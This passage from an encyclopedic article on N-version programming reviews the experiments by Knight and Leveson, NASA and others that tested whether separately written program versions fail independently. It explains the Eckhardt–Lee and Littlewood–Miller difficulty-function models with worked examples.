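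A more reliable solution is to vote on the average pressure first, so that all the versions compare the same number with the limit. But every version must then calculate that average at that point, which leaves the teams less freedom to choose different designs. Knight and Leveson made a similar but broader complaint that the later UCLA process specified too much of the design.

Some problems have more than one right answer. If two routes are equally short, two correct route planners may choose different ones. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum considers the lack of good ways to handle multiple correct results one of the factors limiting the practical use of N-version programming.

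### Independence as a conjecture

Avizienis always presented the central premise as a conjecture. The 1977 paper called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate programming efforts "will greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults". In 1985 he wrote that the method's effectiveness depended on whether the conjecture was valid. His 1990 review added two more conjectures. The first was that greater differences between versions should make unrelated faults less likely to produce the same wrong result. The second was that even when versions contain related faults, their differences may make the wrong results dissimilar.

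Separate teams probably avoid sharing some kinds of mistakes. Two programmers are unlikely to mistype the same symbol in the same formula, for example, but they may both misunderstand the same difficult point.

All three conjectures are also weaker than failure independence. Suppose one program rejects 29 February as an invalid date, while another accepts it but miscounts the days up to it. Their faults and outputs differ, but both programs fail on the same date.

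Avizienis made one argument that does not rely on probabilities. If a fault affects only one version, the others can mask it without interrupting the service. This is true as long as the others are working correctly at that moment, but it does not establish how many faults affect only one version.

Knight and Leveson objected that phrases such as "low probability" had no number attached, so no experiment could test them. They also found it odd that Avizienis thought it too early to concentrate on numerical results when he apparently thought the method was ready for use in commercial aircraft. The assumption that versions fail independently does give a numerical prediction, which they tested on 27 separately written programs and rejected.

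## Tests of independence with human programmers

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, designed an experiment mainly to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Other researchers had already found shared faults in multi-version programs, but Knight and Leveson argued that none of the earlier studies allowed a statistical conclusion about independence.

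### The Launch Interceptor experiment

The task was to write part of a simplified anti-missile system, a problem that originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes, along with a set of parameters, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first checks 15 conditions. One of them is true if at least one set of three consecutive points does not fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the answers in pairs, using a 15-by-15 table of "and", "or" and "not used", and gives the launch signal only if all the relevant combinations are true. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results: 225 from the table, 15 from the conditions, and the launch decision.

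An earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had revealed ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to their programmers, which made it less likely to cause shared failures.

Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote one version in Pascal. Of the 26 who returned a questionnaire, 14 were undergraduates and 12 were graduate students, and 21 had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree programs. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each version, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

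They then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years.

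Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 others failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and eight versions failed in two of those cases.

### What independence would have predicted

Some shared failures would occur even if the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson needed to know how many to expect. They estimated each version's failure probability from its own failure count. If the failures are independent, the probability that none of the 27 versions fails on a given input is

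P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one version fails, P₁, is a sum of 27 terms, one for each version failing while all the others succeed. The probability that two or more fail is then

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

In this experiment P is about 0.000126, so independent versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11.2. The test statistic z measures how many standard deviations separate the observed number K from the expected number, where n is the number of inputs:

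z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

With K = 1,255, Knight and Leveson obtained z = 100.51. If the failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 in only about one in 100 experiments, so they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. That level understates the strength of the evidence, since a z of 100 practically rules out chance.

A large z is strong evidence of dependence but does not measure how much the dependence matters, so the counts are more useful for that. Shared failures were about ten times as common as expected under independence, and the excess was far greater when three or more versions failed on the same input. The expected numbers below are calculated from the failure counts of the individual versions.

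| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | about 0.001 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 | practically 0 |

Some pairs of versions tended to fail on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably have had no failures in common. Other pairs came close to independence. Version 22, the least reliable version, shared 15 failures with version 6, compared with the 11 expected if they were independent.

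In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved versions from both universities, which suggests that the students did not make the same mistakes just because they had taken the same courses at one university.

### The faults behind the shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 versions, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically sound for the angles in question, but the programs had to compare numbers to only six significant digits, and cosines change very slowly near 0 and 180 degrees. Angles of 179.95 and 180 degrees, for example, are clearly different, but their cosines, −0.9999996 and −1, are the same to six digits. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made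 more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at any one of them is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and only 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed, but the first version failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed.

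Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the other fault to a poor understanding of geometry. Neither came from the specification. The acceptance test also missed simple slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a coordinate. One of these slips caused 1,297 failures, but only one version contained it.

Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations for the large share of common faults, and both could be true. First, some parts of the problem may be harder than others. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Second, compilers and testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving the shared faults in the programs.

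### How much voting helped

Voting still reduced the average failure rate about 18-fold. In a later reply to their critics, Knight and Leveson reported average failure rates of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions voting together.

If the same versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about one input in a million, roughly 640 times less often than a single version. The actual rate was more than 30 times as high. This gap is larger than the tenfold excess of shared failures because inputs on which many versions fail make disproportionately many trios fail. When two of the 27 versions fail on an input, 25 of the 2,925 possible trios fail, but when eight versions fail, 588 trios do.

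Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one problem and said that the result might not extend to others. They also said that it did not mean N-version programming does not work. They recommended deferring its use in crucial systems until more evidence was available.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point almost five years after first publishing the experiment.

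Avizienis dismissed Knight and Leveson's results as a measure of a "casual programming process" and of "classroom programmers". In a later UCLA study, teams of two worked for 12 weeks over the summer on full research assistants' salaries, whereas each of Knight and Leveson's students had worked alone as part of a course. Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, and that they could not see how pay or a summer schedule would make similar mistakes less likely. They also had a counterexample in an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose version had failures that coincided with those of a version by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

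The critics also complained that the experiment had no required development method and no rules to keep the programmers apart. Knight and Leveson replied that they had isolated their programmers in the same way as the UCLA study, and that some of the students were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. They had not required a common development method, but that did not mean the students had used none. Their specification was six pages long because they had left out all information about algorithms so that the designs could differ as much as possible. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms and intermediate results. The critics thought the greater length indicated a larger programming task. Knight and Leveson thought the UCLA specification left the teams with nearly identical designs, and that both tasks were small by industrial standards.

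Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 inputs completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had already tested their own programs, that few versions failed the acceptance test, and that the resulting failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published. In one UCLA experiment, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those inputs might have been chosen to be difficult.

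Joseph's complaint is still partly valid, because a program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst of the 27 versions had about a one-in-seven chance. More testing would certainly have removed some of the faults, but it is less clear that the remaining failures would have been independent. Knight and Leveson cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. One possible reason is that testers overlook the same special cases as programmers.

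The critics' best evidence was the UCLA study, which produced six versions in six languages. Before acceptance, the teams removed 82 faults, and only one pair was identical. Avizienis and Lyu presented this as a major disagreement with the Knight–Leveson result. But they had counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the study had tested for independence. Later testing of the accepted versions revealed five more faults, two of them identical. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that shared faults are harder to remove than others.

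In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the faults in the 27 programs in more detail and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably not reduce correlated failures much. They judged this from the kinds of mistakes they found, without directly comparing different environments.

Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implied that others could repeat the procedure. But the study's full specification was published, and according to The Shape of Code, Ron and colleagues used it for their 2026 repeat with AI coding agents.

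### The NASA experiment

A larger experiment sponsored by NASA began in 1985 and answered several of the criticisms. It also brought the two sides together, as Knight and Kelly both co-wrote its main report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The experiment used 20 versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified.

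The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors mounted in pairs on the four faces of a pyramid-shaped unit. It must detect failed sensors and work without them. Each version went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests, far more than in the Knight–Leveson experiment, before the researchers ran it on 920,746 inputs.

Two or more versions failed on 21,545 of those inputs, and the most that failed together was eight, on six inputs. Knight and Leveson report that the NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, even though its development method was closely related to the one used at UCLA.

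Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to the programmers' mistakes. The programs compared the readings from six pairs of faces to find a faulty sensor. Five versions from three universities went wrong when four of these comparisons were out of tolerance, generally because their programmers had assumed that this could not happen. All five failed together on 47 inputs for this reason.

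But versions sometimes failed together because of different mistakes. Most of the double failures came from two versions, one from UCLA and one from the University of Illinois. Neither reset the program's best estimate of acceleration after a system failure, yet this shared mistake never made them fail on the same input. Instead, the Illinois version's failures overlapped with those caused by another fault in the UCLA version, a variable with the wrong starting value. Walker and Caglayan's counts imply that the two versions failed together on at least 20,000 inputs, compared with about 2,400 if they had failed independently.

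Walker and Caglayan also concluded that having programmers work at different sites did not significantly reduce related mistakes, as the Knight–Leveson experiment had already suggested. A few pairs of versions failed together less often than independence would predict, but nobody had planned this.

As before, voting helped despite the dependence. Walker and Caglayan's counts give an average failure rate of about 0.005 for one version and 0.0004 for three voting together, a 13-fold improvement. Knight and Leveson report 0.006 and 0.0002, which would be a 30-fold improvement. The difference may come from how the researchers weighted inputs with different numbers of failed sensors.

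### A repeat in Hong Kong

Lyu later helped repeat the NASA experiment with a cleaner specification and 34 teams of undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared the two sets of programs, which were written 17 years apart in different countries and programming languages.

Some mistakes occurred in both experiments. For example, four of the Hong Kong teams and 11 of the NASA teams failed to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. In both experiments, the display module produced related faults most often, although it was comparatively simple. Cai and colleagues suspected that programmers had paid too little attention to it. If so, teams can share faults even in the simpler parts of a program.

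The acceptance tests removed most of these faults. On 100,000 further inputs, only four of the 34 versions failed, and no more than two failed on the same input. There were 57 coincident failures, close to the 63 or so expected if the four versions had failed independently.

This is the best result for N-version programming among these experiments, but relying on it would be risky. The agreement comes from averaging quite different pairs. One pair failed together 25 times, when about eight were expected, and another never did, when about 17 were expected. All the coincident failures involved one poorly written version, whose programmers had hard-coded some intermediate results to suit a particular test.

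Cai and colleagues estimated that three versions voting together were about 15,000 times as reliable as one. This is too high because they counted each coincident failure as defeating only one trio. Any pair of the 34 versions belongs to 32 trios, and correcting for this reduces the improvement to about 460-fold. The same error inflates their more cautious estimate of 900 to 20,000. A 460-fold gain is still far larger than the gain in either American experiment.

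### Three ordinary versions or one good one

These results don't settle whether N-version programming is worth the money. In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued that it often is, even though versions do not fail independently. He compared spending a fixed budget on several versions of ordinary quality with spending it all on one excellent version. If the best available methods make a single program only a few times more reliable, three ordinary programs and a vote may be the better use of the money. Hatton also thought this advantage would grow as the required reliability increased.

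With the average figures from the Knight–Leveson experiment, three versions would be the better choice unless tripling the spending on one version made it about 19 times as reliable, which would be hard to achieve. Comparing three versions with one better-funded version is much more useful than comparing them with perfect independence, because perfect independence is not an option developers can choose.

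Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, questioned Hatton's claim that the advantage grows with better software. To imitate a better development process, they removed the least reliable of the 27 Knight–Leveson versions one at a time and recalculated the gain from voting. The gain was 19-fold for the full set and 92-fold after they removed the worst 15, which they read as support for Hatton.

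However, the trend was not smooth. Removing the worst four versions lowered the average failure rate per version from 0.0007 to 0.00019, but also reduced the gain from 19-fold to 7-fold. The later figure of 92 appears to depend on only about four shared failures in a million inputs, so it is weak evidence for a trend.

In the NASA data, Littlewood and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern. They compared six conditions that differed in how many sensors had failed. Voting made the system only about twice as reliable in the condition where single versions were most reliable, but 64 times as reliable in one of the harder conditions. Their modeling also indicated that dependence could rise or fall as versions improved, and they doubted that anyone could predict which. These findings weaken both Hatton's general rule and the critics' expectation that better development would bring failures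 closer to independence.

A developer could also spend the money on recovery blocks instead of voting. Walker and Caglayan used the NASA data to compare the two. With an acceptance test that missed 5% of wrong results, recovery blocks were more reliable than voting when there were fewer than five versions. But their calculation assumed that the test would fail independently of the programs, and the experiments had just cast doubt on that kind of assumption.

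Knight and Leveson objected mainly to using the method as proof of extreme reliability. Regulators in practice allowed no more than about one failure in a billion hours for the most critical aircraft systems, and nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this. Hatton's argument does not conflict with theirs, because three versions can be good value for money without being reliable enough to meet that limit.

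### Thousands of contest programs

All the experiments so far used a few dozen programs written for one or two problems. Meine van der Meulen, a researcher at City University in London, found a much larger supply in the Online Judge, a website where people around the world submit solutions to programming problems. Miguel Revilla gave him the programs and worked with him on some of the resulting papers. For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen had access to more than 2.5 million programs written to over 1,500 specifications.

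He built a system that automatically compiled the programs and ran them on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs for most problems. It recorded which inputs each program failed on. He could then calculate how reliable a randomly chosen pair would be, and repeat the calculation for groups of programs with different average reliability. He compared pairs for sixty specifications.

The pairs in his study were used to detect failures, so the dangerous case was a failure that went undetected. For reliable programs, using a pair reduced the probability of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average. Failures of unreliable programs were close to independent.

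These two findings are consistent, because pairing unreliable programs brings little improvement even when they fail independently. If each program fails on one input in ten, an independent pair fails together on one in 100, only a tenfold improvement. If each fails on one input in 10,000, independence would give a 10,000-fold improvement, and a 100-fold improvement falls far short. A developer who measured independence on rough early versions could therefore be much too optimistic about the finished ones.

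Van der Meulen also tested pairs of programs written in different languages, chosen from C, C++ and Pascal, and found a small further improvement. The three languages are fairly similar, so this result is weak evidence about more unusual combinations. Run-time checks, which test whether a program's result is plausible, also reduced failures, but by much less than a second program and far less consistently. Whether a check helped depended largely on whether it happened to match the programmers' mistakes.

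The size of the collection is a great advantage, but he had no control over who took part or how they worked. He lists self-selection, the small size of the programs and an abnormal debugging process among the disadvantages. Contestants could submit a program, learn only that the answer was wrong, and try again, unlike developers of safety-critical software.

His 100-fold average is nevertheless broadly consistent with the Knight–Leveson data. Two randomly chosen versions from that experiment both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, 54 times less often than a single version. A majority of three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37 in a million. The pair does better only where it is acceptable to stop when the two versions disagree.

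## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, yet their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation a year before the experiment's results appeared. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they showed that even programs developed completely separately fail independently only if every input is equally hard to handle.

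### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, treated developing a version as drawing a program at random from all those that different teams might write from one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on it. They called θ(x) the intensity of coincident errors, and later papers call it the *difficulty function*. An input is difficult if a large share of the possible versions fail on it, whatever the reason.

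Two versions are separately developed, in the model, if drawing one has no effect on which program comes up as the other. Both then fail on a given input x with probability

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

For any single known input, then, the failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the system's reliability depends on an average over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones. If E stands for that average, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

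P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the versions failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is the variance of θ, the average squared distance between an input's difficulty and the mean difficulty. It is zero if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult, and positive otherwise. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

They compared the versions to a pair of coins. Suppose that under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, that under another each does so 60% of the time, and that the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both do so with probability 0.26, not 0.25. Neither coin affects the other. Seeing one land tails simply makes it more likely that the current condition favors tails. In the same way, if one version fails, the input is probably a difficult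 one, which makes it more likely that the other version fails too:

P(second fails, given that the first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

In the Knight–Leveson data, one version's failure raises the chance that another fails too from about one in 1,400 to one in 54.

Failures are dependent because some inputs are harder than others, not because inputs are hard on average. If every input has the same 30% chance of making each program fail, the programs fail independently. Very reliable programs can be far from independent if their few failures occur on the same rare inputs.

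### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that θ is 0.1 on each of them, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

If 1% of inputs are difficult, and each of two versions has a 10% chance of failing on a difficult input and never fails on the others, each version fails with probability 0.001. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input with probability 0.001², or 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.0001, which is 100 times higher, because the first version fails only on difficult inputs, and the second has a 10% chance of failing on those too.

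With three versions and a majority vote, the formula 3p² − 2p³ still holds for each input. On a difficult input, the vote fails with probability 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028, so over all inputs it fails with probability 0.01 × 0.028 = 0.00028. Voting therefore reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 3.6 compared with one version. If the versions failed independently over all inputs, the factor would be more than 300.

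In every row of the next table, the average version fails on 1,000 of every million inputs, but the failures are concentrated on fewer inputs with each row. The last two columns give failures per million inputs.

| Share of inputs that are difficult | θ on those inputs | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 280 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |
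| 0.125% | 0.8 | 800 | 1,120 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reliability of single versions is therefore a poor guide to how much a second or third will help. Voting can even make failure more likely, as in the fourth row, where most versions fail on the difficult inputs and outvote the few that are right. The same happens with hardware channels that are more likely to fail than to work, but in software it can happen on a few inputs even when the versions are very reliable on average.

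Adding versions to the vote helps on inputs where θ, the share of the version population that fails, is below 0.5 and hurts where it is above 0.5. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which more than half the population fails, plus half the share on which exactly half fails. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions worked best, and adding more made the system worse. They also proved that if no input causes more than half the population to fail, voting is on average at least as good as using a single version.

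In another example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that θ was zero on about 99% of inputs and ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 on the rest, so that an average version failed on two inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but under their model it took 17. They had almost no data on real difficulty functions and chose these numbers as an illustration, so the example shows only how large the error from assuming independence could be.

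### Where difficulty comes from

Some inputs are harder for programmers to handle correctly than others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of flight-control software, which is harder to get right for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in good weather.

The structure of a calculation can also make an input difficult. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor protection programs that caused coincident failures although the faults had little or nothing in common. The programs calculated several conditions and gave a positive output if any of them was true, so a mistake in one condition affected the output only when all the others were false. Suppose two programs each get one condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs. Each program then fails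 on about 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on about ten inputs per million, ten times as many as if their failures were independent, because both programs' mistakes can affect the output only on the same 10% of inputs.

Bishop calls this error masking. The Launch Interceptor problem that Knight and Leveson used combines many conditions in this way, and he reports that masking alone could make coincident failures there ten or a hundred times as common as under independence. He suggests the problem may be close to a worst case for masking, which is a good reason not to apply its exact figures to other software. But the NASA sensor program had little potential for masking, and its versions still failed together more often than independence would predict.

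Hardware can behave in the same way. R. P. Hughes published a very similar model in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's. An emergency cooling system might have two identical pumps, though it needs only one. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood points out that a pump may fail today and work tomorrow under the same conditions, whereas a program that fails on an input always fails on it. An AI model whose answers vary from run to run is more like the pump, and a difficulty function can describe its repeated runs too.

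Hardware engineers often summarize such dependence with a β-factor, the probability that a failure in one channel comes with a common-cause failure in the others. Littlewood cites a 1981 study that put it between 0.07 and 0.4 for systems with some data. The corresponding figure in the worked example, 0.1, is within that range. The study considered a two-out-of-three system that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each channel could fail on 1.8% of demands if failures were independent, but would have to fail on less than about 0.5% with realistic common causes.

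### Using two different processes

Eckhardt and Lee's model describes teams that are free to work as they like. A project manager can also require them to work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Development processes A and B each have their own difficulty function, and the probability that a version from each fails on a random input is

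P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance of the two difficulty functions, is positive if inputs that are difficult for one process tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. If the two functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose each of the two processes has its own set of difficult inputs, covering 1% of all inputs, and each of its versions fails on any given input in that set with probability 0.1. How often a version from one process fails on the same input as a version from the other depends on how much the two sets overlap.

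| Overlap between the two sets | Inputs difficult for both | Both versions fail, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 100 |
| Half | 0.5% | 50 |
| One in 100 | 0.01% | 1 |
| None | 0% | 0 |

In the third row, the pair fails as often as independence predicts, because inputs that are difficult for A are no more common among B's difficult inputs than among inputs in general. With no overlap, the pair does better than independence predicts, but only by one failure per million. Most of the benefit comes from reducing the overlap, and a manager can gain a lot from different processes without coming near independence.

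Negative covariance would be more useful for assessing a system than for improving it. If engineers knew the covariance was negative, they could multiply the two failure probabilities and be sure the result was not too optimistic. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify that assumption for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in what the 2001 paper calls a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes experiments on forced diversity as scarce, especially for large populations of programs.

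### When different processes are sure to help

Under one condition, using two processes cannot make a pair worse on average. The square of θA(x) − θB(x) is never negative, so on every input

θA(x) × θB(x) ≤ ½ (θA(x)² + θB(x)²)

This means that, averaged over all inputs, the versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If a manager has no reason to prefer two A versions to two B versions, one of each is at least as good as two of either. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to neural networks, lists this indifference as one of three conditions for reducing common failures. The other two are that the design decisions are logically unrelated and that their common failures have different causes.

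The condition applies to pairs of versions rather than single versions. Equally reliable versions from different processes do not always make a more reliable pair than versions from a single process, although Littlewood and colleagues say they do. Suppose every version from process A fails only on a particular 0.1% of inputs. Versions from process B fail on those inputs half the time and very rarely on any others, for the same overall failure rate of 0.1%. Two B versions then fail together on about 250 of every million inputs, but an A version and a B version fail together on 500, so replacing one B version with an equally reliable A version doubles the joint failures.

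A second development process can be very different from the first and still produce versions too unreliable to improve the pair. Suppose versions from process A fail with probability 0.1 on the inputs that are difficult for them, and versions from process B fail with probability 0.2 on those same inputs, although most of B's failures occur elsewhere. An A version and a B version then fail together twice as often as two A versions. Conversely, Littlewood and colleagues note that two mediocre but very different processes can produce a better pair than the two best processes.

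Littlewood and Miller showed that when one working version is enough, spreading the versions as evenly as possible over the available processes is best, other things being equal. With five versions and three processes, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote among three versions, where mixing processes can increase failures. Suppose there are three kinds of difficult input, each making up 1% of all inputs. Process A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the third and first. A vote among three A versions fails on 2% of inputs. A vote among one version from each process fails on 3%, because two of the three are wrong on every difficult input. Mixing still helps when one working version is enough, since an A version and a B version fail together on only 1% of inputs.

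### Average pairs and actual pairs

Both models predict averages over all the versions that teams might have written, but a developer has to judge the particular versions the teams actually wrote. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the averages with an imaginary population of four programs and five inputs. The inputs, here called V to Z, occur with probabilities 0.99, 0.001, 0.004, 0.0045 and 0.0005 respectively.

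| Program | Probability that a team writes it | Fails on | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | W and Y | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 0.2 | X and Y | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.4 | X and Y | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Z | 0.0005 |

A randomly drawn program fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the probability if failures were independent. But hardly any actual pair is close to this average. Program 4 never fails together with any of the others, and 42% of random pairs match it with a different program. Programs 2 and 3 always fail together, and as a pair they are less reliable than the average single program.

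Eckhardt and Lee acknowledged that a particular pair of versions might fail together less often than independence predicts, but they compared drawing conclusions from one such pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses. Bishop found examples among the faults in the reactor programs. In one case, a fault in one program could only produce a 1 where the correct answer was 0, and a fault in the other could only produce a 0 where the correct answer was 1, so the two faults could not make both programs wrong on the same input.

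The quantities in the models are also hard to estimate. Estimating θ(x) for even one input would require many separately written versions, and a real project has two or three. Researchers have estimated the variance from experiments with many versions, but those estimates do not give the variance for a new project.

Engineers can measure how often each version fails on broad classes of input, and the same reasoning applies to these classes. Suppose that 10% of inputs occur during landing, and that each of two versions fails on 1% of those and on 0.01% of the others. Even if the versions failed independently within each class, they would fail together on about ten inputs per million, eight times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure probabilities. The true rate is probably higher, because difficulty also varies within each class. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat such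 a calculation as an upper limit on the reliability that a developer may claim, not as an estimate of it.

The average probability of failure can also understate the value of a second version. In a hypothetical case that Littlewood and colleagues describe, adding a second version only halves this average, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the developer can now be 99% confident that the system's probability of failure is below 0.001, rather than below 0.01, because the second version protects against the first being unusually bad. For someone who will build only one system, this may matter more than the average.

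The models also simplify by treating successive inputs as unrelated, which suits a reactor shutdown system that acts a few times a year. In an aircraft, each sensor reading depends on the one before, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating a whole flight as one input. Eckhardt and Lee also assumed a perfect voter and counted the system as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Counting failures this way is too pessimistic for a system that can stop safely.

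### Shared tests and other common influences

Both models assume that nothing links the teams' work. In practice, the teams may receive the same corrections to the specification, or their programs may be tested on the same inputs. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examined what happens when developers test two versions and remove the faults they find.

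Suppose each version has a 10% chance of failing on a certain input before testing, and a randomly generated set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing the fault. After testing, each version fails on the input with probability 0.05. If the two versions are tested with separately generated sets, both fail with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. If they are tested with the same set, there is a 50% chance that it misses the fault in both, so both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005. Sharing the tests doubles the probability that both fail without making either version less reliable. It also means that the versions no longer fail independently on a single known input, which the earlier models assumed they did.

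When tests are hard to generate but easy to run, developers can instead run both sets on both versions. In the example, the probability that both versions fail is then 0.0025 again, and each version's own failure probability falls to 0.025. Separate tests make more sense when running them takes most of the effort.

Testing two versions by comparing their outputs can miss errors they share. In the worst case it misses every coincident failure, so it makes each version more reliable without making the pair more reliable. Popov and Littlewood point out that, with enough such testing, the versions would fail only together, and the pair would be no more reliable than either version alone.

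Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, generalized this to any uncertain event or choice that affects both teams, which they call a common influence. Each common influence can add another covariance term to the probability that both versions fail. Observing more coincident failures than independence predicts therefore does not by itself show whether some inputs were harder than others or the teams were not really separate.

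The choice of algorithm shows how such an influence works. Suppose that there are two suitable algorithms, and that each makes a different 0.5% of inputs difficult, with a failure probability of 0.2 on those inputs. Each team is equally likely to use either one. An average version then fails 1,000 times per million inputs, but the number of coincident failures depends on how the teams choose:

- If a manager picks one algorithm at random for both teams, the versions fail together 200 times per million.
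- If each team picks separately, they fail together 100 times per million.
- If the manager makes sure that the teams use different algorithms, they never fail together.

Salako and Strigini proved that moving from the first arrangement to the second never makes a pair worse on average, provided the two development processes are otherwise identical and each team's own chances stay the same. These conditions matter because dropping a shared test altogether would also remove a common influence, but it would leave more faults in both versions.

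If the processes differ, separation still cannot hurt as long as the influence affects both teams in the same direction on every input. A change in the delivery date plausibly meets this condition, because extra time should help both teams and a shorter schedule should hurt both. Salako and Strigini also showed that the earlier result about mixed pairs still holds under common influences. If two A versions would be as good as two B versions, a pair with one of each is at least as good.

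The third arrangement in the example works because the manager coordinates the teams to make them differ, so complete isolation is not always best. Boeing did not use different application software in the 777's flight controls, arguing that isolating the teams would obstruct useful communication. Salako and Strigini question this argument and see a range of possible compromises between complete isolation and a single version.

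Their results apply to pairs in which one working version is enough, not to majority votes. They show which arrangement is better on average, but not by how much. They also don't settle whether teams should share the answers to their questions about the specification, because that depends on probabilities a project manager will rarely know.

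## Design assurance levels and credit for dissimilar software in DO-178C

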